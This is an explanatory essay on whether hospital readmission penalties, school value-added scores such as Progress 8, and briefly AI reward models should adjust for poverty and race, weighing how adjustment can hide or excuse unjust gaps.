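# Which variables a score or reward should adjust for when adjusting would excuse an injustice

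## How adjusting a score can make an unjust gap look normal

Risk adjustment means judging a surgeon, school or hospital against the result that a typical one would have had with the same people. A surgeon who takes the sickest patients will lose more of them than a colleague who takes healthy ones, and a raw death rate would make that surgeon look worse. Statisticians therefore use past data to estimate how many deaths to expect among patients of that age and health, and compare the actual number with the estimate. Hardly anyone objects to adjusting for age or illness, but adjusting for poverty, race or dialect can hide an injustice. People in disadvantaged groups often start out worse off and also get worse treatment. Past data reflect both, so an estimate that takes the group into account can count the effects of bad treatment as expected.

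Hospital readmissions, meaning returns within 30 days of discharge, illustrate the problem. Suppose that 15% of a country's better-off patients and 20% of its poor patients are readmitted, and that one patient in five is poor. The overall rate is then 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 20% = 16%. One hospital treats only poor patients, and 20% of them are readmitted.

The usual measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the actual rate divided by the expected rate. A ratio above 1 is worse than expected. A formula that ignores poverty uses the national rate of 16% as the expected rate, so the hospital's ratio is 20/16 = 1.25, or 25% worse than expected. A formula that includes poverty uses the national rate for poor patients, 20%, so the ratio is 1.00 and the hospital is rated as average.

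Now suppose somebody knew why poor patients come back more often. Three of the five extra points come from bad housing and lack of money, and two come from worse care. It would be unfair to blame the hospital for the three points, and wrong to excuse it for the two. The right expected rate is 15% + 3% = 18%, and the right ratio is 20/18 = 1.11, which neither formula gives. Other splits of the five points give other right answers:

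| Extra points due to worse care | Right expected rate | Right ratio | Ratio without adjustment | Ratio with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 20% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 of 5 | 18% | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 5 | 16% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 of 5 | 15% | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The last two columns never change because both formulas use only the national rates, which don't show what causes the gap. The unadjusted formula gives the right answer when worse care accounts for four of the five points, but only by coincidence, because its result depends on the share of patients nationally who are poor. If half of all patients were poor, the national rate would be 17.5% and the hospital's unadjusted ratio would drop to 1.14, even though nothing inside the hospital had changed.

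Real hospitals show a similar pattern. Safety-net hospitals, which treat an unusually large share of poor or uninsured patients, often have higher readmission rates than others. *Reliability of the American Community Survey Estimates of Risk-Adjusted Readmission Rankings* cites research in which the difference often became negligible once researchers accounted for patients' socioeconomic status. That result doesn't rule out worse care at safety-net hospitals, because a simple adjustment brings the ratio to 1.00 in every row of the table, including the row where bad care explains the whole gap.

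The adjusted ratio also doesn't show when care for poor patients gets worse everywhere. If the share who come back rises to 22%, both nationally and at this hospital, the adjusted expected rate rises to 22% too and the ratio stays at 1.00, while the unadjusted ratio rises to 1.34. When the expected rate includes an unjust gap, the gap no longer counts against anyone, and the adjustment normalizes an inequity. Lipska, Altaf and colleagues (2023) give the same warning in *Adjustment for Social Risk Factors in a Measure of Clinician Quality* about a measure they built for Medicare, the US federal health insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. They write that adjustment in a national program can make worse results for some social groups an expected outcome of American health care.

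The unadjusted formula is also unfair to some hospitals, though. If the hospital fixes everything wrong with its care and lowers its rate to 18%, its unadjusted ratio is still about 1.13, while a hospital with only better-off patients scores 0.94 for care that is no better.

### Poverty in a causal diagram

The expected rate in the example is a *learned objective*, a standard that somebody fits to data and then uses to reward, rank or pay. Poverty is a candidate *covariate*, meaning a measured fact about a case, other than the outcome, that the model may use. *Conditioning on* poverty, or adjusting for it, means comparing each patient's result only with what is normal for equally poor patients.

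Whether it is wise to adjust a hospital's readmission score for poverty depends on how poverty is connected to readmission. Poverty affects patients' housing and money, and a patient with a cold flat and no cash for prescriptions recovers badly and is more likely to be readmitted. Poverty also affects the quality of care, because poor people may use different hospitals or get less attention in the same ones, and the quality of care affects readmission. Finally, poverty makes people ill, which sends them back to hospital.

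A *mediator* is a variable through which one thing affects another. Housing, care and illness are mediators between poverty and readmission. A *confounder* is a common cause of two things, which makes them rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. When the question is how a hospital affects its patients, poverty is a confounder because it influences both which hospital people go to and how likely they are to be readmitted regardless of what the hospital does. The textbook advice is to adjust for a confounder. But when the question is how much of poverty's effect on readmission comes through the care patients receive, poverty is the cause being studied, and adjusting for it removes the effect we want to measure.

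In the example, following the textbook advice and comparing poor patients only with other poor patients removes the three points due to hardship from the hospital's score. It also removes the two points due to bad care, because the typical hospital for poor patients has the same fault. An adjustment that draws on differences between hospitals in effect assumes that poor patients go to hospitals as good as everyone else's. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and medicine, identified this assumption in *Accounting for Social Risk Factors in Medicare Payment* (2017) and thought there was evidence against it.

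Even adjusting for illness requires care. Lipska and colleagues' measure counts unplanned hospital admissions among patients with several chronic diseases. It adjusts for the diseases a patient has at the start of the measurement period, but not for later changes. A doctor who keeps a patient's diabetes under control during the year deserves credit for the lower admission rate, and adjusting for the improvement would remove that credit. In causal terms, the patient's later health is a mediator between the doctor's care and the outcome.

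Poor patients also tend to be sicker at the outset. Among the 4.7 million patients whom Lipska and colleagues studied, those with full Medicaid benefits as well as Medicare had 44% more admissions than the rest before any adjustment. Medicaid is public insurance for people with low incomes, so researchers use being *dual-eligible* for both programs as a marker of poverty. After adjustment for age and 47 variables describing illness, frailty and disability, the excess was 11%. So a formula that adjusts for illness but not poverty still removes most of the gap between poor patients and others. Some of that illness may come from earlier bad care, which is not the present doctor's fault but may be someone else's.

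### Four things to do with a variable

A designer can use poverty as a variable in four ways, and a formula that avoids one of them can still use the others.

The designer can make poverty an input to the model that produces the expected rate, which raises the expected rate for poor patients from 16% to 20%. This is what most people mean by adjustment, and it works patient by patient.

The designer can instead keep poverty out of the model and constrain the result by group, for instance by requiring that hospitals for the poor and hospitals for the better-off lose the same share of their income on average. Medicare has done something close to this since fiscal year 2019 through peer grouping, which penalizes a hospital only to the extent that its ratio exceeds the median among hospitals with similar shares of dual-eligible patients. If every hospital for the poor has a ratio of 1.25, none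 of them is penalized, but their ratios stay at 1.25.

A rule about groups can instead encourage closing the gap. In its policy for rate year 2026, Maryland's Health Services Cost Review Commission (HSCRC) offered hospitals a reward for reducing the socioeconomic gap in readmissions among their own patients. A hospital qualified only if its overall readmission rate, adjusted for case mix, had not gone up. Without that condition, a hospital could close the gap by letting its better-off patients do worse.

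Separate reporting shows the public each hospital's figures for better-off and poor patients, such as 15% and 20%, without combining them into one score. People can then compare how two hospitals do with the same kind of patient. The National Academies committee called stratified reporting by patient group the only approach that lets Medicare monitor disparities, because an adjusted score has already removed the gap. But small hospitals may have too few poor patients for a reliable figure, and publishing the figures does not by itself change what anyone gets paid.

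Finally, the designer can change which outcome the score measures. Medicare already does this to a small extent by leaving some planned readmissions out of its measures. A designer could go further and count only the readmissions that better care would have prevented. In the example, this would shrink the gap from five points to two and remove the need to include poverty in the formula, although somebody would have to decide which readmissions were preventable. The choice of outcome can matter more than any covariate. The committee pointed out that low spending on a patient may reflect unmet need rather than an absence of waste, so a score that rewards low cost can reward a hospital for neglect.

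### Medicare's readmission penalties

The longest-running public argument over these choices concerns Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Congress created it in the Affordable Care Act, and the penalties began on October 1, 2012, the start of fiscal year 2013. In theory, hospitals that coordinate care and prepare patients well for going home will readmit fewer of them. eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts*, part of the online federal regulations, caps the penalty at 1% of a hospital's base payments in fiscal year 2013, 2% in 2014, and 3% from 2015 on.

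*Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a summary by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, lists six conditions and procedures for which readmissions count toward a hospital's penalty: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery and planned hip or knee replacement. CMS will add sepsis in fiscal year 2030, according to its *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). An unplanned readmission within 30 days counts whatever the reason, even if the patient goes to a different hospital. The penalty reduces the base payment for all of the hospital's traditional Medicare admissions, including those for conditions not on the list. Maryland's hospitals are exempt under an agreement between the state and CMS.

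Medicare uses a slightly more elaborate ratio than the one in the example. The denominator is the number of readmissions expected if the same patients had gone to an average hospital. The numerator is a prediction rather than the raw count, and it combines the hospital's own record with data from all hospitals. This pulls small hospitals toward the national average, so a few unlucky cases have less effect on their ratios. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) illustrates the calculation with a hospital that has 10 predicted readmissions among its heart attack patients. An average hospital would be expected to have 15 with the same patients, and the national rate is 12%, so the hospital's adjusted rate is (10/15) × 12% = 8%. If the average hospital were expected to have only 9, the adjusted rate would be 13.3%.

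"The same patients" can only mean patients with the same recorded characteristics, and somebody has to choose which ones to record. The original formula used age, sex and other illnesses but not race or socioeconomic status (Martsolf, Barrett and colleagues, 2016, *Impact of Race/Ethnicity and Socioeconomic Status on Risk-Adjusted Readmission Rates*). It therefore gave a poor man of 70 with heart failure the same expected risk as an equally ill rich man of 70.

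Medicare deliberately left socioeconomic factors out of the adjustment. Shortly before the penalties began, American Medical News (2012) reported that Medicare saw a need to examine the role of these factors but wanted to avoid adjustments that would create different standards of quality for different patients. In the same report, Nancy Foster of the American Hospital Association predicted that hospitals would lose a substantial amount of money and find it harder to help their communities.

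Martsolf and colleagues recalculated the ratios with hospital records from 15 states for 2011 and 2012, adding each patient's race and an index of social conditions in the patient's ZIP code area. The penalty changed for 83.8% of hospitals, with an average decrease of 14.4% among those whose penalty fell and an average increase of 25.6% among those whose penalty rose. Safety-net and rural hospitals were much more likely than others to benefit. However, the average changes amounted to roughly 0.1% or less of Medicare's total base payments to these hospitals. An area index measures a patient's own poverty only roughly, so these figures may understate the effect of using a better measure. Even so, they suggest that the dispute was at least as much about what the score should mean as about money.

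Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* that Medicare is cutting payments to 2,334 hospitals under the program for fiscal year 2027. That is 80% of hospitals, up from 78% the year before. These are the first penalties to include patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of all beneficiaries.

### The same question in a reward model

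Developers of AI systems face a similar choice when they score a chatbot's answers to different groups of users. They train the chatbot partly with a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to give each answer a number, and the training favors answers with higher numbers. Suppose answers to people who write in standard English average 70 points and answers to people who write in a minority dialect average 60. The dialect speakers may be asking harder questions, or the chatbot may be misreading them. If the developers compare each answer only with other answers to the same group, the ten-point gap disappears from the scores, along with any sign of the misreading. If they compare all answers with one overall average, answers are marked down because the questions were harder. Unlike a hospital readmission, which is a recorded event, a reward is an estimate of somebody's opinion,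 and the people who supplied the preferences may themselves have marked down answers that suited dialect speakers.

### Six positions

People who would leave social variables out accept the ratio of 1.25, because they think a hospital owes its poor patients the same results as anyone else and should not be excused in advance for worse ones. Supporters of adjustment think a fair comparison compares like with like. Nerenz and colleagues, whose 2021 proposal Lipska and colleagues summarize, would make adjustment the default when there are valid empirical arguments on both sides. Jaffery and Safran, in the same summary, would never adjust the outcome score for social risk. They would adjust the payment instead, so that the public still sees 1.25 but the hospital does not lose money for treating the poor. Researchers who work with causal diagrams would sort the paths from poverty to readmission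 into fair and unfair ones, excuse the three points that run through housing and money, and arrive at 1.11. Others would first ask which decisions the prediction is for, such as which patients should get a nurse's visit after discharge, and then use every variable that improves those decisions, including poverty and race. A final group thinks designers should replace the outcome with one closer to what patients need, instead of focusing on the covariates.

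## The case for leaving social variables out

People who favor leaving poverty out of a hospital's score can accept that poor patients return to hospital more often. They hold that a hospital owes poor patients the same quality of care as rich ones, and that its score should reflect that duty. According to American Medical News, Medicare gave a version of this reason in 2012, when it wanted to avoid different standards of quality for different patients. *Risk adjusting Medicare Advantage star ratings for socioeconomic status*, a commentary on the quality ratings of Medicare's private plans, makes the objection more bluntly: adjustment "unfairly locks in lower expectations" for the people who most need better care.

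The argument depends on two meanings of the word "expected." It can describe a prediction, as when a statistician expects 20% of poor patients to return to the hospital, or a rule, as when a parent expects a child home by ten. In a payment scheme, the predicted rate also acts as a rule, because a hospital loses money when it exceeds that rate.

The 20% comes from what hospitals achieved with poor patients in earlier years, so past neglect becomes part of the standard. A hospital that goes on neglecting its poor patients to the usual degree meets that standard exactly. Fitting the formula to past results has this effect even if the statistician doesn't think poor patients deserve less.

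One could say the same about illness. If hospitals used to treat heart failure badly, the expected readmission rate for heart failure includes the effects of that bad care, yet hardly anyone wants to drop heart failure from the formula. Supporters of exclusion can answer that heart failure would send people back to hospital even after excellent care, and that nobody has a particular reason to suspect hospitals of treating these patients worse than others. People do have reason to suspect this with poverty and race. So the argument applies to variables that may have influenced how well hospitals treated people, not to every standard based on past results.

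### Standards, information and incentives

Critics of adjustment often make three claims at once, and evidence against one of them leaves the others standing.

The *symbolic claim* is that a public body should not publish a formula in which worse results for poor people count as normal. The objection is to what the formula expresses, so it would stand even if adjustment changed nothing at any hospital. But it depends heavily on which variables the formula names. Adjusting for age and illness already removed most of the gap in the study by Lipska and colleagues, so an objection only to the mention of poverty is weak.

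The *informational claim* is that an adjusted score hides the gap from people who might act on it. That is true, but an unadjusted score can hide a gap too. Suppose one patient in five is poor at each of two hospitals. At the first, 15% of better-off patients and 20% of poor patients return. At the second, 14% and 24% do. Both hospitals have an overall rate of 16% and a ratio of 1.00 with or without adjustment, although the gap is five points at the first and ten at the second.

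Only separate figures for each group would show the difference. *Risk adjusting Medicare Advantage star ratings for socioeconomic status* recommends them, and reports that the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which develops measures of health plans, is splitting results by socioeconomic status where gaps persist. Once those figures are public, an adjusted score hides very little. The concern that adjustment hides information is a good reason to publish group figures, but it doesn't by itself rule out adjustment.

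The *incentive claim* is a prediction that if Medicare accepts a higher rate for poor patients, hospitals will do less to lower it. According to Medical Xpress (2016), the National Academies committee thought that accounting for social risk would probably reduce some harms of Medicare's payment programs but could also weaken the incentive to improve care for vulnerable patients. The committee wanted Medicare to monitor any method for side effects.

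Adjustment would weaken the incentive to improve most once a hospital's rate falls to the average for poor patients, which is 20%. Suppose that the penalty grows in proportion to the ratio's excess over 1, and that 24% of patients return to a hospital for the poor. Without adjustment, its ratio is 24/16 = 1.50, and each percentage point it cuts lowers the ratio by 1/16, or about 0.06. With adjustment, its ratio is 24/20 = 1.20, and each point lowers the ratio by 1/20, or 0.05. At first, then, improving reduces the hospital's penalty by similar amounts under both formulas. At 20%, the adjusted penalty reaches zero, while the unadjusted penalty keeps falling until the rate reaches 16%. Many hospitals that serve poor patients will be near 20%, since that is the average for those patients.

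But the unadjusted formula also creates a perverse incentive. A hospital that replaces a poor patient with a better-off one can expect fewer readmissions without improving anyone's care.

### Contextual value added and Progress 8

England has judged its schools both with and without adjusting for pupils' background. In the late 2000s the government published *contextual value added* scores, which measured pupils' progress after this adjustment. The coalition government that took office in 2010 withdrew the scores because, it said, they entrenched "low aspirations for children because of their background." FFT Education Datalab, which quotes this reason in *Solutions to problems with Progress 8* (2019), doubts that they did this, but agrees that the scores were hard to explain and somewhat unstable.

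The change made a large difference to individual schools. The University of Bristol's *Research briefing 32* describes a comparison based on data from 2010, the only year for which the government published both contextual value added and a newer measure called expected progress. The two measures produced very different rankings and different lists of underperforming schools.

In 2016 the government adopted Progress 8. It takes a pupil's total score across eight subjects in the GCSE exams, which pupils sit at 15 or 16, and subtracts the average score of pupils nationally who did equally well in tests at the end of primary school. A school's score is the average of these differences. A score of +1 means that its pupils got one grade more per subject than pupils elsewhere with the same primary results. The formula adjusts only for those results. Schools whose scores were below −0.5 and significantly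 different from zero fell short of the government's minimum standard and faced extra scrutiny from inspectors, while the highest-scoring schools were exempt from routine inspection for a year.

The government argued that society should expect a poor pupil and a rich pupil who perform equally well at 11 to perform equally well at 16. Leckie and Goldstein (2019), in *The importance of adjusting for pupil background in school value-added models*, call this position inconsistent. If expecting less progress from poor pupils entrenches low aspirations, then so does expecting lower grades from pupils who did badly in primary school, which is how Progress 8 works.

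A defender of Progress 8 can answer that primary results describe pupils before they start secondary school, whereas a gap that opens between 11 and 16 develops while the school is teaching them. But poverty continues to affect pupils at home during those five years, so the timing shows only that the school could have contributed to the gap.

Many schools set targets for individual pupils based on how earlier pupils with similar backgrounds did. Leckie and Goldstein warn that such targets, used mechanically, could perpetuate past inequities. Others think targets can encourage schools by showing them how many pupils beat the average for their group. Leckie and Goldstein say researchers still need to study which effect is larger, so the claim about low aspirations lacks good evidence either way. The claim is also more plausible for a target that a teacher sees next to a child's name than for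 an adjustment inside a league table.

Leckie and Goldstein also raise the problem of perverse incentives. A school can protect an unadjusted score by not admitting pupils who are likely to make slow progress, or by excluding them before the exams, and good teachers may avoid schools that the formula marks down. They point to a rise in exclusions in England over the previous two years, which some people blamed partly on schools gaming the system. The rise is suggestive, but it doesn't separate the effect of leaving out background from the effect of high-stakes scores in general.

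### How far the rankings would move

To find out how much the choice mattered, Leckie and Goldstein recalculated the 2016 scores of 3,098 schools, using records of about 503,000 pupils. They kept the government's method and added seven facts about each pupil: age, gender, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs, eligibility for free school meals at any time in the previous six years, and how deprived the pupil's neighborhood was.

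Pupils eligible for free meals, a common marker of poverty in England, were 27% of the total and made 0.43 grades less progress per subject than the rest. The national average is zero, so poor pupils averaged about −0.31 and the others about +0.12. A school that taught only poor pupils, and did as well with them as schools typically do, would score about −0.31 and probably count as below average.

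The seven additions improved the prediction of individual pupils' results only modestly. Primary results alone accounted for 57% of the variation in GCSE scores, and the fuller model accounted for 62%. Yet 574 schools, or 19%, moved at least 500 places in the national ranking, and 110 of them moved more than 1,000. Pupils with similar backgrounds tend to attend the same schools, so small corrections to their individual scores add up instead of canceling out. The effects on some types of school were large:

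| Schools | Average Progress 8 | After adjustment for background |
|---|---|---|
| London | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| North East of England | −0.11 | 0.02 |
| Sponsored academies, which usually replace failing schools | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Grammar schools, which select by exam | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Girls' schools | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| The one Sikh school | 0.34 | −0.19 |

The Sikh school shows that adjustment can raise the standard a school is held to as well as lower it. Its pupils made more progress than pupils nationally with the same primary results. But 86% of them were Indian, and Indian pupils across England made even more progress, so the adjusted formula rated the school below average. People who want one standard for everybody can object to this higher standard as much as to a lower one for the poor. The same effect explains much of the fall in London, where many pupils belong to ethnic groups that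 make fast progress.

The figures are also relevant to the charge that adjustment excuses bad schools. Adjustment would have cut the number of schools below the government's minimum by just over a third, from 303 to 196. Of the original 303, 180 stayed below the minimum, 115 moved up one band to "below average," and only eight reached "average." Sixteen other schools fell below the minimum for the first time because their results looked poor once the formula accounted for their advantaged pupils. Adjustment would have spared many schools a label with serious consequences, but nearly all of those schools would still have been rated below average.

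Leckie and Goldstein conclude that systems which ignore background probably reward and punish the wrong schools, but their numbers alone can't establish that. The adjusted formula sets the average for every group of pupils to 0.00, whether the group fell behind because of hardship at home or because its members attended worse schools. If poor pupils do get worse teaching, some of the 123 schools that adjustment would remove from the list belong on it.

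The University of Bristol's policy briefing on this work, *The Government's Progress 8 school performance measure*, recommends that the government rely less on Progress 8 and publish an adjusted score alongside it in the league tables. Schools Week reports that researchers repeated the recommendation after analyzing 2018 data from 3,165 schools, and that critics again warned of low aspirations. With both scores in the tables, parents could see the gap and how a school compared with others that had similar pupils.

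### Progress 8 in 2026

There are no current Progress 8 scores to adjust. Pupils who took GCSEs in 2025 and 2026 never sat the primary tests, which the government canceled in 2020 and 2021 because of COVID-19, according to the University of Bristol's *Progress 8 cannot be calculated for 2025 and 2026*. The Department for Education's *Secondary accountability measures* (2025) rules out a replacement for those two years. Schools still publish their exam results, but for now the official comparison doesn't adjust even for pupils' earlier attainment. This omission disadvantages schools whose pupils start far behind. The scores are expected to return in late 2027, after the pupils who took primary tests in 2022 have sat their GCSEs, according to School Atlas' *Why Your School's Progress 8 Score Has Disappeared*.

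The government intends to keep the measure, but in February 2026 it proposed changes in the Department for Education's public consultation *Key stage 4 performance measures and targeted RISE extension* (2026). The main changes concern which subjects count. The department also suggested an additional measure for pupils who start secondary school well behind, many of whom have special educational needs. Its summary of the changes does not mention adjusting for poverty or ethnicity.

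That omission would matter more if the department sorted schools into bands by rank, as it wants to do, instead of by testing whether a score differs significantly from the national average. If the bands were fifths, each would hold about 620 of the schools in Leckie and Goldstein's data, so most schools that moved 500 places would also change bands.

Ministers promised a decision by the summer but had not made one when Booth reported on the delay in October (*Delay to Progress 8 reforms could hinder GCSE choices*, 2026). On November 30 the government opened a new consultation, *Education for all* (Department for Education, 2026), which includes Progress 8 and runs until February 7, 2027. The public argument has mostly been about subjects. The government wants more pupils to take arts courses, while others fear for the humanities. The schools minister, Georgia Gould, has promised to "carefully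 monitor" the reforms (Kenney, *DfE to 'carefully monitor' progress 8 reforms, minister says*, 2026).

### What the hospital or school can change

Whether an unadjusted penalty helps depends on what the hospital can do about the gap. In the readmissions example, the hospital can remove the two points due to worse care by improving its care. It may also be able to offset the three points due to hardship, perhaps by giving patients their medicines before they leave or by sending a nurse to visit. If such steps work and the hospital can afford them, the case for exclusion covers all five points, even though the hospital isn't to blame for the hardship.

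If the steps don't work, or cost more than the hospital has, the incentive claim fails. The hospital's ratio stays above 1 even if its care is as good as any other hospital's, and the penalty takes money from it each year without improving anything. Leckie and Goldstein similarly say that equal progress for poor and rich pupils is an unrealistic target for schools, at least in the short run.

The informational claim is stronger in these cases. A government can act on cold flats and prescription prices even when a hospital can't, and it needs figures that show the gap. FFT Education Datalab makes a similar distinction for schools. In its view, ignoring disadvantage becomes a real problem only when people use Progress 8 to judge how effective a school is, and the original purpose of publishing school results was transparency.

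Supporters of exclusion often point to hospitals and schools that do well with poor people as proof that others could too. *Reducing disparities requires multiple strategies*, another commentary on Medicare's ratings, quotes the National Academies' reply that success at some providers doesn't mean success is equally easy on average, and that the test for adjusting should be whether good care is harder to provide, not whether it is impossible. The reply seems right but incomplete. Among thousands of hospitals, some will do well by luck, and others have more money or patients who are less severely poor. Still, the successes show that 20% is not a natural limit, and an adjusted formula treats it as good enough.

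The same commentary describes an adjustment that keeps some past neglect out of the standard. Medicare's Categorical Adjustment Index, which corrects the ratings of private plans, is based on differences between members of the same plan, so it doesn't adjust for differences in quality between plans. A readmission formula could compare poor and better-off patients at the same hospitals in the same way. If the two points of worse care come entirely from poor patients going to worse hospitals, the gap inside each hospital is three points, and the formula gives the right expected rate, 18%. But if hospitals treat their poor patients worse than others on the same ward, the gap inside each hospital includes that neglect, and the formula still excuses it.

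## The case for adjusting so that like is compared with like

Suppose a hospital that treats only poor patients lowers its readmission rate to 17%. In the running example, a hospital with no faults in its care would readmit 18% of such patients, so this one is doing unusually well. Without adjustment for poverty, its ratio is 17/16 = 1.06, which is worse than expected, and Medicare fines it. Adjusting for poverty lowers the ratio to 17/20 = 0.85. Someone looking for a hospital that cares well for poor patients would therefore be able to find it only in the adjusted ranking.

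Supporters of adjustment think that this kind of mistake is common with unadjusted scores, and that it harms poor patients. The fines take money from the hospitals these patients use, and give every hospital a reason to prefer other patients.

### The National Quality Forum's panel

The National Quality Forum reviews and endorses the quality measures that Medicare and similar programs use. Until 2014 its criteria required developers to leave race and socioeconomic status out of their risk models and report results by group instead, because the forum feared that adjustment would hide disparities. By then Medicare had attached rewards and penalties to many measures, and the forum asked a panel of experts to review the rule. The panel's report, *Risk Adjustment for Socioeconomic Status or Other Sociodemographic Factors* (2014), recommended dropping the ban.

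The panel reasoned that a comparative score should show how hospitals would compare if they all had the same mix of patients. On that view, poverty is a confounder just as heart failure is. The panel agreed that a formula should never adjust for the treatment itself. Adjusting infection rates for how often staff wash their hands, for example, would excuse hospitals where staff don't wash them often enough. But a hospital can't change a patient's income or schooling, so the panel did not count these as part of the treatment.

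The report illustrates the effect with three imaginary hospitals. Nationally, 2% of better-off patients and 3% of low-income patients die, and one patient in five has a low income.

| Hospital | Low-income patients | Deaths, better-off | Deaths, low-income | Overall rate | Rate adjusted for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2% | 3% | 2.2% | 2.20% |
| B | 60% | 2% | 3% | 2.6% | 2.20% |
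| C | 60% | 2% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.45% |

Hospital B looks worse than A only because it has more low-income patients, and adjustment removes the difference. Hospital C loses more of its low-income patients than the others do. With its mix of patients, its expected rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 3% = 2.6%. Its ratio of observed to expected is therefore 2.9/2.6 = 1.115, and multiplying by the overall national rate of 2.2% gives an adjusted rate of 2.45%, which is still above the national rate. However, the example assumes that the national rate of 3% for low-income patients reflects low income and not bad care, which opponents dispute.

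The panel wanted a measure adjusted only if its developer had both a plausible reason why a social factor affects the outcome and data showing that it does. Poverty is not a plausible reason for a patient to catch an infection from a hospital's catheter, so the rate of these infections should not be adjusted for it. Whether patients fill their prescriptions depends partly on money, so adjustment might be appropriate there. A developer could also leave out a factor because it affects the outcome mainly through worse care. Every adjusted measure would have to come with instructions for reporting results by social group, so that gaps between groups stayed visible.

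The panel found no good evidence for or against the fear that hospitals would stop trying. It pointed out that statisticians refit these formulas from time to time, so the allowance for poverty would shrink as hospitals closed the gap. However, the allowance would also grow if the gap widened.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services had paid for the report but supported none of its draft recommendations, according to McKnight's Long-Term Care News (2014). It argued, among other things, that adjustment could lower the standard of care for disadvantaged people. The forum's board compromised by lifting the ban for a trial period. Fierce Healthcare reports that the forum, judging case by case, saw a conceptual basis for social adjustment in 65 of the 303 measures it considered between 2015 and 2017, and endorsed 17 of those.

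### Avoiding patients and moving money

Both sides of the panel feared wider disparities. Opponents of adjustment worried that hospitals would stop improving care for poor patients, and supporters worried that hospitals would stop treating them. Most members thought the second danger was worse.

Providers and insurers can avoid disadvantaged patients without turning anyone away. Doctors choose where to work, hospital companies choose where to open and close hospitals, and insurers choose which areas to serve. The National Quality Forum cites a study of public reports on surgeons' patient death rates after coronary bypass operations. The reports did not adjust for race, and minority patients' access to the surgery fell. This is the most direct evidence of avoidance, but a surgeon can decline a patient more easily than an emergency department can, so the effect on readmissions may be smaller.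 ACAP, a trade association of 56 nonprofit health plans that serve low-income people and stood to gain from adjustment, told the forum that its members had come across physician practices that wanted to avoid low-income patients.

The panel also cited work by Joynt and Jha, who found that safety-net hospitals were more than twice as likely as others to receive high readmission penalties in the first year. Some of Medicare's other programs give the money they collect to better performers, which tend to be large, well-financed urban systems with fewer vulnerable patients. SGIM, a physicians' society, calls this a "Reverse Robin Hood" effect in *Social Risk and Equity in Medicare's Mandatory Value-Based Payment Programs* (2024). Chatterjee and Werner (2019), in *The hospital readmission reduction program and social risk*, describe how a hospital with thin margins could lose money, be unable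 to afford the improvements that would raise its score, and lose money again the next year.

### How much the penalties would change

How serious that spiral is depends on how much of the penalty comes from poverty. Joynt Maddox, Reidhead and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting for social risk factors impacts performance and penalties*, examined claims for 2,952,605 patients in traditional Medicare whom hospitals treated for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia between December 2012 and November 2015. Under Medicare's own formula, safety-net hospitals had higher readmission ratios than the most affluent hospitals for all three conditions:

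| Condition | Safety-net hospitals | Most affluent hospitals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.020 | 0.986 | 0.034 |
| Pneumonia | 1.031 | 0.984 | 0.047 |
| Heart failure | 1.037 | 0.977 | 0.060 |

Patients were more likely to return if they were poor, disabled, unstably housed or living in a disadvantaged neighborhood, or if their hospital drew many of its patients from such neighborhoods. When the researchers added social factors to the formula, the differences in the table fell by half. More than half of the safety-net hospitals would have paid a smaller penalty, and between 4% and 7.5% would no longer have paid one. Together they would have saved $17 million.

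The half that remained could reflect hardship that claims data don't record, or worse care, and the half that disappeared is just as ambiguous.

Joynt Maddox and colleagues call the financial impact potentially major. According to RevCycleIntelligence's *Social Risk Adjustment Reduced HRRP Penalties for Safety-Net Hospitals*, the $17 million is an annual figure for the fifth of hospitals with the most dual-eligible patients. If the program covered about 2,900 hospitals then, as it does now, that is roughly $29,000 per hospital in that fifth, less than one nurse's salary. But the average hides some large effects. RevCycleIntelligence cites another study in which adjustment would lower the penalty by 0.63 percentage points for the tenth of hospitals it affected most, a large change given that the maximum penalty is 3%.

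Three years earlier, Bernheim, Parzynski and colleagues (2016) had reached what looks like the opposite result in *Accounting For Patients' Socioeconomic Status Does Not Change Hospital Readmission Rates*. They also started from Medicare's formula and added socioeconomic status. The readmission rates of hospitals with many poor patients changed by about 0.1%, and only 3% to 4% fewer of these hospitals reached the threshold for a penalty.

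Part of the explanation is that the teams measured different things. Chatterjee and Werner point out that Bernheim's team measured social risk by income alone, while Joynt Maddox's team included housing, disability and neighborhood. Commins (2016) reported in *Debate on Effects of Social Determinants on Hospital Readmissions Continues* that advocates for safety-net hospitals similarly complained at the time that Bernheim's study lacked detail. Barnett, Hsu and McWilliams (2015) had already found that patient characteristics missing from Medicare's formula explained much of the difference in risk between patients at hospitals with high and low readmission rates. A formula with one rough measure of poverty can easily miss most of that difference.

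The two results are also closer than their titles suggest. Bernheim's 3% to 4% is not far from the 4% to 7.5% of safety-net hospitals that escaped a penalty in the later study. A small change in a hospital's rate can also mean a large change in its penalty, because the penalty in those years depended on how far the ratio exceeded 1. If adjustment lowered the heart failure ratio at safety-net hospitals from 1.037 to 1.022 and raised the ratio at affluent hospitals by the same amount, the difference between them would halve. The safety-net hospitals' readmission rate would change by about 1.4%, which a researcher comparing rates could fairly call negligible, but the ratio's excess over 1 would shrink by 40%.

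Studies of other measures also find that adjusting matters little for the average provider but more for those near a cutoff. In *Evaluation of Changes in Veterans Affairs Medical Centers' Mortality Rates*, hospital rankings with and without socioeconomic factors correlated at 0.98 or higher, yet about 12% of hospitals moved into a different fifth. Most of these were in the middle of the ranking, and their adjusted death rates barely changed, but a payment rule with sharp cutoffs would still have treated them differently depending on whether the rankings were adjusted for those factors.

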